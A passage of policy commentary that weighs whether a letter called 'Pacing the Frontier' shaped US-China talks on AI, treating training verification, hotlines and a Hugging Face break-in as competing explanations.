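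Talks with China about AI weren't new either. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, to discuss the technology's risks. Both sides could therefore have found a dialogue easy to agree on at a summit that was also about trade.

The content of the talks between the two governments would be better evidence of the influence of *Pacing the Frontier* than the fact that they are talking. The tools the letter requests would require some way for each country to check what the other is training. If American negotiators propose that, the letter's influence becomes much more plausible, though OpenAI had also discussed slowing down with the White House before the letter came out. If the talks cover only hotlines and accidents, the break-in at Hugging Face is probably enough to explain them.
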